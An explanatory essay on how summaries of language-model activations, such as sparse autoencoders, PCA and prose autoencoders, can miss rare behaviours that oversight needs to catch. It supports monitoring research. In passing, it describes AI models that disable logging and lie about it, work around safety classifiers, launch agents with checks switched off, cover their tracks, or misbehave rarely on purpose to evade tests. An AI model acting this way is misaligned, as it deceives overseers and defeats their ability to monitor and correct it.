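# Can compressed summaries of model internals hide the rare behaviours oversight most needs?

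## What summaries of model internals are and what it means for one to hide something

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and turns the result back into text. Overseers can read the text, but they also want to know what happened in between, because a model can compute things it never writes down. There are far too many numbers to read, so overseers read a compressed summary, which is any shorter description that stands in for the numbers. Developers mostly judge these summaries by their average accuracy over a large body of text. Rare computations have little effect on that average, so the summaries may omit the ones an overseer would most want to see.

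Suppose a model behaves well in all but one conversation in a million. In that one, it disables a logging tool and tells the user that the tool was already broken. An overseer monitors the model through a summary that a developer fitted to 100,000 ordinary conversations. There is about a 90% chance that this sample contained no case of the misbehaviour. The summary will describe the bad conversation in terms learned from other text, such as software, log files and apologies. The overseer may still notice the misbehaviour if it draws on parts that are common in ordinary text, such as the lying found in crime novels, and if the summary captures those parts well.

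### Activations, features and superposition

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, the components of each layer take this vector as input and add their output to it. The activation at layer 30 is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first 30 layers. In a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per vector, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 300 million numbers.

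A single number in the vector often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that the model uses to represent one property or concept, such as "this text is in French". On this picture an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the token in question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as a useful approximation. Some concepts seem to occupy curved or many-dimensional shapes that no single direction captures.

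A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model represents more than d features by using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in very small networks, which began to represent extra features once each feature was absent from most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours represented in two dimensions. Red, green and blue can be drawn as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only red is present, a reading along the red arrow gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a decoder can discard by setting negative values to zero. When red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel out. The overlap therefore causes little error as long as the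 features seldom occur together.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, since one number might respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons. If the hypothesis holds, no choice of d axes can give every feature its own axis, so anyone who builds a readable summary needs a rule for choosing which features to recover.

### Summaries that rebuild the activation

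The usual rule is reconstruction. An encoder turns the activation h into a description, and a decoder turns the description back into a vector ĥ. The reconstruction error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two, and whatever is left over, h − ĥ, is the residual. Squared distances are hard to interpret on their own, so researchers usually report explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − μ‖²

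Here E is the average over a body of text, and μ is the mean activation. A summary that always returned μ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At a score of 0.8, a fifth of the variance is missing, and we can't tell from the score which fifth.

There is also a version for one feature at a time, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write as

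R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − gᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the true strength of feature i and gᵢ is the value that a decoder reads back. An overseer would much rather have this number, for the feature behind the dangerous behaviour. But computing it requires knowing fᵢ, and for a trained language model usually nobody does.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest summary method in use. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. The summary is an activation's coordinates along the first k of these directions. No other linear encoder and decoder using k numbers reconstructs the activations with less error. Barez and colleagues trace its use on neural networks to 1991, when Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. PCA has at most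 d directions, all at right angles, so it cannot give each of many overlapping features its own coordinate.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with a large learned dictionary of directions, commonly several times as many as the activation has dimensions. For any one activation only a few entries of the dictionary may be nonzero, and the decoder adds up the matching directions. In the standard form, training minimises

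‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z is the list of entries, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets the price of using them. A common variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries, with k often somewhere between 32 and 150. The dictionary is bigger than the activation, but the description of any one activation is short: a few dozen entries and their strengths. To find out what an entry stands for, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is strongest and proposes a label, such as "Arabic text". The literature often calls these entries features too. That blurs a distinction worth keeping, because a feature belongs to the model, an entry belongs to the summary, and the two need not match.

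A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of entries with prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective does not require the text to be readable. They get readable text from how they initialise the two models and from an added penalty.

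Developers already use these tools on models they are about to release. Anthropic tried SAE entries in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, a Claude-based investigator compared NLA descriptions with transcripts, looking for places where they diverged.

A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property. To detect lying, for example, they might use a thousand activations from honest answers and a thousand from lies. The probe returns a score for that property and does not reconstruct the activation. Whoever picks the examples can give a rare property as much weight as they like, which is an advantage when someone has named the property in advance. *Position* (Peng,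 Movva and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reconstruction holds less information than the original activation, so a classifier that works from the reconstruction is at a disadvantage. Its case for SAEs rests on concepts that nobody can name beforehand. A list of everything the model represents might reveal a kind of sabotage that no one thought to label, which a probe for lying will not flag.

### Four senses of "rare"

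If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, its misbehaviour is rare across inputs. The computation behind it is absent from nearly all conversations and nearly all collected activations.

A computation can also be rare within an input. An agent working on a software task may produce 100,000 tokens and decide to bypass a safeguard during ten of them. Even if this happened in every run, it would occur on only one token in 10,000. An overseer who reads the summary at only a sample of tokens to save money may well miss those ten.

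Faint features, like rare ones, have little effect on average reconstruction error, even if they are common. A feature might be present on every token but contribute a vector only a hundredth as long as the whole activation. Reconstruction error is measured in squared length, and the feature's share of the activation's squared length is roughly one part in ten thousand.

Finally, a behaviour can be absent from the data used to train the summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on text like that used to pretrain language models, but auditors apply such tools to conversations and agent transcripts. A behaviour could appear in a tenth of those transcripts and never in the training text. It would then have no weight in training, and collecting more text of the same kind would not change that.

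These can occur together. A one-in-a-million misbehaviour is by definition rare across inputs, so it is probably missing from the training data. The decisive tokens may also be few, and the signal on them may be weak.

### Why oversight cares about the tail

A single user can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million fault, but a developer cannot, because the model handles so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. People send language models billions of queries a day. Tests before release are far smaller, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* how a model could give only safe answers in a small beta test, then reveal dangerous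 information somewhere among billions of requests.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much a small test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When they took only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

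Much of the misbehaviour that developers catch is about this rare. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.001 per cent, the model prepared to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, earlier versions of that model broke rules and then covered their tracks.

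Behavioural testing can easily miss behaviours this rare. Anthropic's automated audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model, so a behaviour that surfaced in one session in 100,000 would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of appearing at all. The sessions are aimed at situations likely to provoke trouble, but this helps only if someone thought of the right situation. Anthropic accepts that for some behaviours no feasible number of investigations would be enough.

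A model might deliberately make its misbehaviour rare by acting badly at random, with a probability so low that a test of a few thousand samples would probably miss it. Anthropic tested for this ability by instructing models to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. Without a source of randomness or a ready-made procedure in the prompt, none of the models took the action in 4,000 samples per setting, so for now this is a concern about later models.

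Reading a model's internals is appealing partly because it might reveal a disposition that shows up in outputs too rarely for behavioural tests to catch reliably. A summary of those internals helps with this only if it is reliable on the same rare cases. If it is weakest there, it will tend to fail when the tests do, and an overseer who treats the two checks as independent will be too confident.

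### Three ways of hiding

An overseer may see nothing wrong in a summary even though the dangerous computation is present in the activation. One possible reason is that the summary has lost the information. If two activations differ only in the dangerous feature and the encoder gives both the same description, no reader can tell them apart from that description, and the difference ends up in the residual. An overseer who keeps only the summary cannot recover it, but one who also stores the residual can, because the summary and the residual add up to the original activation.

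The summary may also blend the behaviour into broader entries. The conversation with the disabled logging tool activates entries for software, log files and error messages, perhaps a little more strongly than usual, and the overseer sees what looks like a routine debugging session. SAE entries can also mislead because they are too narrow. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe splitting, where one concept is spread over several entries, and absorption, where a specialised entry activates in place of a broader one in some cases. For example, if an overseer watches an entry for threats but the SAE has a separate entry for blackmail, the threat entry may stay at zero on a blackmail letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive entry does not mean the information is absent.

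The summary may also have a good entry for the behaviour, but one that no reader would recognise. A label is a hypothesis, and one based on a handful of strongly activating texts can be wrong about unusual ones. The model may use a concept for which people have no word, a possibility that Barez and colleagues include in their definition of a concept. In an NLA's description, an odd phrase might carry information to the reconstructing model while a human reader takes it for padding. Volume is also a problem, since the largest dictionaries have millions of entries.

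Researchers can tell these cases apart if they have labelled examples of the behaviour. They train one probe on the activations and another on the summaries of the same activations (for prose, a classifier that reads the descriptions). If the probe on activations succeeds and the probe on summaries fails, the summaries have lost the information, or at least a simple classifier can't recover it. If the probe on summaries succeeds only by combining many entries, the behaviour is blended. If a single entry is enough but its label doesn't indicate the behaviour, the problem is how the entry has been interpreted. Explained variance cannot separate these cases. Coverage, the share of the concepts a model represents that have a recognisable counterpart in the summary, is closer to what an overseer needs, because it falls when concepts are lost, blended or badly labelled. Researchers can't run the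 probe comparison for behaviours nobody has thought of, because they have no labelled examples of them.

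## Theory of what a reconstruction objective keeps and drops

When a developer fits a summary by minimising average reconstruction error, each feature's priority depends on how often it occurs, multiplied by the squared error caused by leaving it out. We can work out exactly which features PCA keeps, but the same reasoning gives a rougher answer for SAEs, which can also fail in more ways.

### The threshold in principal component analysis

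Take a feature that is present on a fraction p of tokens. When present, it adds a vector of length a along a fixed direction φ, and otherwise it adds nothing. Suppose that nothing else in the activation varies along φ, and that the feature's presence is unrelated to everything else. The activation's coordinate along φ is then a with probability p and 0 the rest of the time, so its variance is

p·a² − (p·a)² = p(1 − p)a²

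Under these assumptions φ is itself one of the principal directions. If λₖ is the variance along the last of the k directions that PCA keeps (the smallest retained eigenvalue, in the usual vocabulary), the feature stays in the summary only if

p(1 − p)a² > λₖ

For a rare feature, 1 − p is almost 1, so the left side is close to p·a². A feature 100 times rarer than another must be ten times as strong to contribute the same variance.

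Suppose a feature appears on 1 token in 100,000 and carries 20 per cent of the activation's squared length when it does. It then contributes 0.00001 × 0.2, or two millionths, of the total variance. Removing it from a summary with an explained variance of 0.800000 would lower the score to 0.799998. Reported to three decimal places, both scores would be 0.800, so comparing them would not reveal the loss.

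The feature is nowhere near the threshold either. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the average direction holds 1/5,000 of the variance. If the last retained direction holds half of that, or 1/10,000, a feature with a 20 per cent share of the activation would have to appear on at least 1 token in 2,000 to be retained. At 1 token in 100,000, even a feature that made up the entire activation would reach only a tenth of the threshold.

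On the token where the feature occurs, however, the extra error is large. If the summary would otherwise have missed 20 per cent of that activation's squared length, it now misses 40 per cent. The average error barely changes because the other 99,999 tokens have no extra error.

The formula also goes to zero as p approaches 1. A feature that is always on at the same strength is part of the mean, which PCA subtracts first. A disposition that a model represented identically on every token would therefore not appear in the principal components.

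### How a sparse autoencoder's entries get allocated

An SAE has far more directions to give out, but still a limited number. If no entry covers a feature, each occurrence adds roughly the feature's squared strength to the error. A new entry for it therefore reduces the average error by about

frequency × mean squared strength

minus whatever the sparsity penalty charges for using the entry. With more features than entries, the best allocation gives entries to the features with the largest products.

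Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, build a theory of dictionary size on this idea. They assume that each entry serves a single feature and that different features lie in directions at right angles to each other. The total loss is then Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of entries devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on it. In the simplest case, where all features are equally strong and one entry captures a feature completely, the optimal dictionary of N entries contains the N most frequent features. They add that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet picked up concepts roughly in order of frequency.

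How rare a feature a dictionary can capture depends on how fast feature frequencies fall. The theory assumes a power law, with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to i to the power −(1 + α). If α is 0.5, a developer who wants to reach features 100 times rarer needs about 22 times as many entries. The remaining error falls as N to the power −0.5, where N is the number of entries, so quadrupling the dictionary only halves the error. In this simplified setting, a big enough dictionary eventually captures any given feature.

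Feature manifolds complicate this. They are the curved shapes on which a model may represent concepts such as the days of the week or the hue of a colour. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, four entries gave a crude reconstruction, and more entries kept reducing the loss a little because each could specialise in a shorter arc. Those extra entries are then unavailable for rare features. A small improvement on something that occurs constantly can reduce the average loss more than fully reconstructing something that almost never occurs.

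The number of features a dictionary captures depends on how quickly extra entries for the same feature stop reducing the loss. Let the loss on a feature fall as n^(−β) when n entries cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of features captured grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large captures only about five times as many features. A single manifold may be enough to sharply reduce the number captured. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were simple directions, and found that a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

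They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their results suggest not. The slow improvement appeared on hollow spheres, where every point lies at the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, improvement stopped at about two entries per dimension. They also looked for tightly packed directions in Google's released Gemma Scope dictionaries, which heavy tiling should produce, and found few. Their estimate of α is less convincing. In two of those dictionaries, the frequency of entries falls with rank to the power −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives an exponent of −(1 + α), so slopes that shallow would make α negative, which is in the harmless regime. Neither reading is strong evidence about α, because dictionary entries are not features.

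Milder versions of the problem do occur. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two clean ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. A small fixed group of entries can span the whole manifold, or many entries can each cover one patch of it. In practice SAEs mix the two, splitting some parts of a manifold too finely and representing others several times. This wastes entries, but nobody has measured how many rare features it displaces.

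### Failures that the objective rewards

Even an SAE with enough dictionary entries for every feature can learn the wrong features, because they sometimes score better on the training objective than the right ones.

Returning to the SAE with one entry for threats and another for blackmail, suppose the model uses two features at right angles, one for threats in general and one for blackmail, and both have strength 1 on a blackmail letter. An SAE with one entry per feature would activate both, for a penalty λ‖z‖₁ of 2λ. If the blackmail entry instead points halfway between the two features, it can rebuild the same vector alone, at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training pushes the SAE towards this solution, in which the threat entry stays at zero on blackmail letters. Collecting more letters will not remove this absorption,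 because the same saving is available on every blackmail letter.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies the population objective, the loss that an SAE would minimise with unlimited data. Merging, where one entry stands for several features, can lower this loss, and so can splitting. Absorption arises when entries learned earlier in training change what is left in the residual, and the next entry fits that remainder instead of a true feature. More data or better optimisation therefore need not cure these failures, because even a perfect optimiser would find them.

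Merging is especially bad for rare features. Suppose a rare feature occurs only alongside a common one that is equally strong and 1,000 times as frequent, and a single entry has to represent both. The direction that minimises squared error points almost entirely along the common feature, with a component of only about one thousandth along the rare one. Someone labelling the entry from its strongest examples would probably name the common feature, and the entry's strength would hardly change when the rare one appeared.

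The ICML paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, the set of inputs on which it is present. In the blackmail example, the threat entry may have the right direction, learned from ordinary threats, and still fail to activate on the letters an overseer cares about. A monitor that raises an alarm when an entry activates depends on the pattern. The two kinds of recovery coincide only under particular conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event.

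Several other results support the view that the objective is at fault. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty, which scores each activation separately and so doesn't reward using the same entry for the same concept across activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that features that overlap with many others shrink in the SAE's output, sometimes until they vanish. In one of its examples, the strongest feature has a true value of 1.0, but the SAE ranks it below another feature that it reports at 0.5. Because this shrinkage comes from overlap, it can affect common features too.

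Better optimisation does help with a separate problem, the slow learning of rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for an isolated feature's direction shrinks in proportion to the feature's frequency. Under plain gradient descent, a feature on 1 token in 100,000 takes at least 10,000 times as long to learn as one on 1 token in 10. Common optimisers such as Adam only partly reduce this disparity. Vafaii and colleagues divide each update by the feature's expected frequency, so that in their idealised setting all features are learned at the same speed. In synthetic tests with one entry available for each true feature, their method detected the rarest quarter of features better than standard SAEs did.

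This is compatible with the ICML result. A slow optimiser may stop before finding a rare feature that the best possible dictionary contains, and a better optimiser will help in that case. But if the best possible dictionary leaves the feature out, a better optimiser will leave it out more reliably. A developer who notices that a feature is missing cannot easily tell which has happened, though training for longer is a simple first test.

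It is less clear how often the predicted failures occur. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 small synthetic runs in which merging never happened, even when every feature belonged to the kind of nested pair that should force it. Splitting appeared in 5 of the 20 runs with a dictionary size of 512. This is evidence against the specific prediction, but the SAEs still failed in a third way. They reached nearly the lowest possible reconstruction error while matching fewer than 4 per cent of the true features that generated the data, and they used about ten times as many active entries as there were active features.

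Theory does not rule out success either. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2026) proves that one training algorithm recovers every feature when the data follow the paper's statistical model, but it is hard to know whether a language model's activations satisfy such assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design embeds assumptions of this sort. Designs that set a threshold for each entry assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. Designs that keep the k largest entries assume that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. Either kind can miss even a common concept if it breaks the design's assumption, so SAEs of different designs may miss different concepts.

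### When low variance does not mean hidden

A feature that adds little variance may still show up in the summary, for reasons that apply to both PCA and SAEs.

Strength can make up for rarity. The feature in the worked example accounts for two millionths of the total variance. A feature that appears on 1 token in 1,000 and carries 0.1 per cent of the squared length there accounts for only one millionth. An SAE would therefore give the rare, strong feature an entry first, even though the other is 100 times as common. A larger dictionary also has more room for rare features. If an SAE with 16,384 entries uses 64 of them on each token, an average entry is active on 1 token in 256. With a million entries and the same 64 in use, the figure is about 1 in 16,000. A feature on 1 token in 100,000 is then about six times rarer than the average entry, compared with about 400 times in the smaller dictionary.

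The PCA calculation assumed that nothing else varies along the feature's direction. In superposition, features overlap, so part of a rare feature will usually lie within the directions that PCA keeps. If PCA keeps 1,000 of 5,000 dimensions, a feature pointing in a random direction retains on average a fifth of its squared length. Two activations that differ only in this feature will then have different summaries. But the retained part is hard to detect because it lies in the directions where everything else varies most.

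An SAE can also represent a rare feature through a combination of broad entries. In the logging-tool conversation, the entries for software, log files and apologies may together rebuild most of the activation, and their combination may be distinctive. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is normal for manifolds, where a group of entries describes the concept, and that anyone who inspects the entries one at a time will find no meaning or invent a false one. They recover such groups by looking for entries that tend to activate together, or tend not to. That method needs many examples of the entries activating, which a one-in-a-million behaviour will not provide.

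Joint representation also lowers the chance that the feature will get its own entry. Suppose the broad entries already rebuild 90 per cent of the rare feature's squared length. A dedicated entry would then recover only the remaining tenth, so its value would drop from two millionths to two ten-millionths. The information may well reach the summary, but in the blended form that a reader is least likely to recognise.

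The counting argument works differently for NLAs, because they have no fixed dictionary and the describing model can in principle mention anything. Description length limits what an NLA can report about a given token. A feature that accounts for 20 per cent of the squared norm of that token's activation is well worth a few words, however rarely it occurs elsewhere. NLAs are therefore likely to omit faint features more than rare ones. Rare features may still be lost, though, because the two models get little training in describing and decoding them.

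### Variance and importance

All of this treats squared length as if it measured how much a feature matters. The model's own computation may say otherwise.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each property determined one output, so the two were equally important to the task, and the networks reached perfect accuracy on both. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

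When PCA kept only two principal components, a network's answers about the easy property could still be perfect, but its answers about the hard one were no better than chance until at least four components were restored. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answers about the hard property by shifting the activations along its direction, without changing the answers about the easy one, which shows that the network was using the hard property. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answers about the easy property, as one would expect if the network encodes the hard property in smaller distances.

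Learning order explains part of the gap, since training a network on the hard property first narrowed it but did not remove it. Properties present in 10 per cent of the data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent, although accuracy was again perfect. This is partly because the variance of a binary property, p(1 − p), is 0.09 at 10 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. Some of the difference may also come from rarer properties being learned later.

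The pattern has exceptions. On images of single objects, one common kind of vision network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. With certain training settings, the small networks slightly favoured the hard property. Still, a safety-relevant feature such as "this statement would mislead this user" seems closer to the hard kind, because it relates several facts to one another and a model probably learns it late. Such a feature could have low variance even if it were common, and if it is also rare, the two effects multiply. Lampinen and colleagues note that SAEs have the same bias as PCA because they are also trained to minimise squared error.

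Conversely, a direction can hold nearly all the variance but almost none of the content. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. They mark tokens that serve as a default target for attention. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

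This makes explained variance nearly useless as a measure of quality. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the dominant direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The total score understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. If one direction held 99.9 per cent of a model's variance, a feature like the one in the worked example, with 20 per cent of the remaining squared length, would change explained variance by two parts in a billion.

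The dominant direction also takes up dictionary entries. On the tokens with massive values, a standard SAE spent about 63 of its 64 active entries on directions that partly overlap with it. Between 38 and 106 entries per dictionary jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, with their other components cancelling out, and the set differed between training runs. These entries ranked highest when Delisle and Tan ordered entries by how much removing them damaged the model. In the main comparison, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen entries. An overseer who concentrated on the "most important" entries would therefore mostly be studying entries that depend on the particular training run.

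In a simple repair, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This cut the error on the remaining content by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested. Many released dictionaries are barely affected by the problem because their developers normalised the activations or removed the extreme ones first. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the overall error.

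The large effect of normalisation shows that variance depends partly on the choice of units. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) compares SAEs trained on two versions of the same information, one of which stretches some directions more than others. If one direction is stretched by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second. In a synthetic test where the stretching had distorted the true features, undoing it raised the match between learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But when the true features themselves had the stretched geometry, undoing it lowered the match from 0.84 to 0.48. A developer can therefore give a faint direction more weight by rescaling it, and later work on reweighted objectives does something similar, but no single scaling is right for every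 feature.

### A summary that ignores frequency

Some ways of compressing activations, such as random projection, don't favour what is common. Random projection multiplies each activation by a matrix of random numbers with fewer rows than the activation has dimensions. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so the method isn't minimising an average error.

Its guarantee comes from a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. For any fixed set of n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into a number of dimensions proportional to log(n)/ε² that changes no squared distance between two of the points by more than a fraction ε. The proof commonly taught today uses a random matrix. A projection onto k suitably scaled random directions distorts a given squared distance by more than ε with a probability of at most

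2·exp(−k(ε²/4 − ε³/6))

A set of n points has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the number of dimensions, k, is large enough, the failure probabilities for all the pairs add up to very little, so a single random draw will probably preserve every distance. With a million activations and a tolerance of 50 per cent, about 780 dimensions give a 99 per cent chance of success. For a billion, about 1,110 are enough.

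This calculation does not depend on how often a feature occurs. If two activations differ only in the rare feature from the worked example, the squared distance between them is 0.2. PCA drops the feature and gives both the same description. The random projection keeps their squared distance between 0.1 and 0.3, even if they are the only such pair among a million activations.

The random projection does much worse, though, on the usual measure, explained variance. If the original space has 5,000 dimensions, 780 random ones capture on average only 16 per cent of the variance, while PCA with the same number would typically capture far more. Explained variance would therefore rank PCA above the random projection, even though the random projection does better on the rare pair.

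The guarantee covers only points fixed before anyone draws the matrix. A new pair of activations is still very likely to keep its distance, provided it wasn't selected for its effect under that particular matrix. A map from 5,000 dimensions to 780 sends 4,220 dimensions to zero, so some differences always disappear completely, and training a model against a known projection could push it towards those differences. Even a preserved distance can be hard to notice, because typical activations lie much further apart than the two in the example. An overseer would need a probe, or some idea of which pairs to compare.

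The main drawback of a random projection is that nobody can read it. Each of its numbers mixes every feature in the model, so no label could describe it. A random projection suits an archive of activations that someone may later probe for a newly discovered behaviour, because PCA may have discarded the information the probe needs.

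## Experiments on synthetic data where the true features are known

Synthetic data lets researchers count how many features a summary has missed, which they can't do for a trained language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. They choose the feature directions and frequencies themselves, add up whichever features are active to make artificial activations, and train an SAE on those activations alone. Then they compare the SAE's dictionary with the list they started from.

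### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature switched on independently, with a strength of about 1, and on average 20 were active at once. In one version, every feature appeared in 1 activation in 160. In the other, frequencies ranged from 1 in 16 down to about 1 in 316,000, to imitate the long tail seen in real SAEs. The SAEs had one entry available per feature and a target of 20 active entries, so both numbers matched the synthetic data.

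Each feature's score was its cosine similarity to the nearest dictionary entry, which is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues compared four dictionary designs. TopK keeps the 20 largest entries for every activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so one activation may get 30 and another 10. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation alone, which pushes general concepts into the smallest one.

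When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them frequent ones. Matryoshka recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

We can estimate the cut-off from the feature frequencies if we assume that an SAE recovers features strictly from most to least common. Recovering 43 per cent would then take it down to features that appear in about 1 in 1,100 activations. Recovering 7 to 9 per cent would take it only to those that appear in roughly 1 in 35, which are nowhere near rare by the standards of oversight. The features below TopK's cut-off make up more than half the list but account for only about 1.4 per cent of the variance. An SAE could miss all of them and still explain 98 per cent of the variance, so most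 of what TopK failed to explain must have been error on common features.

The same calculation suggests that the other three designs blended features. The most frequent 7 to 9 per cent of features account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the variance, so to reach 0.71 these SAEs must have reproduced part of the rest through entries that match no single feature.

### When all features are equally common

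Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because those three designs did even worse when every feature had the same frequency. They still explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any entry. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit on how many entries can be active for each input leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the activations from the wrong directions.

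TopK's two results are the cleanest evidence here about the effect of rarity. Recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent when the feature frequencies changed but the design, the number of dimensions and the average number of active features stayed the same. The dictionary had room for every feature, so a shortage of entries does not explain the loss. Slow learning of rare features probably contributed, and if so, longer training would have recovered some of them.

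### Features that a bottleneck drops outright

A compressed representation can discard some less important features almost entirely instead of keeping a faint trace of each. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. All the features were equally frequent, but the training loss gave each one 10 per cent less weight than the one before. The network represented the first 22 and dropped the last 10, shrinking their directions to almost nothing. The set-up specified no cut-off, and the most important of the dropped features still had about a tenth of the weight of the first feature.

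This network ranked features by weights that Bal chose, not by frequency. In an ordinary squared-error loss, frequency multiplies a feature's contribution in much the same way, so a rare feature could also be dropped. The analogy is imperfect because rare features also interfere less with others, which makes them easier to keep, and because Bal's bottleneck is a layer of the model itself. An overseer loses nothing when the model drops a feature, since the model can't use it either.

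### Setting the wrong number of active entries

Bal then trained SAEs on the 8-dimensional activations and checked how many of the 22 surviving features they recovered. With a limit of four active entries, TopK recovered all of them. With a limit of 13, its reconstruction error was 34 times lower, but it recovered only 11 per cent of the features. On average only about one of the 22 features is present at a time, so 13 is far too many. An SAE that can combine 13 directions in an 8-dimensional space can reconstruct the activations well even if few of those directions match the true features.

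Allowing too few active entries causes a different failure. One toy model has 50 features at right angles, many of them correlated, with about 11 active at once. An SAE limited to 11 active entries recovers every feature, but one limited to a single active entry learns blends of features, which reconstruct the activations better than the true features would under the same limit.

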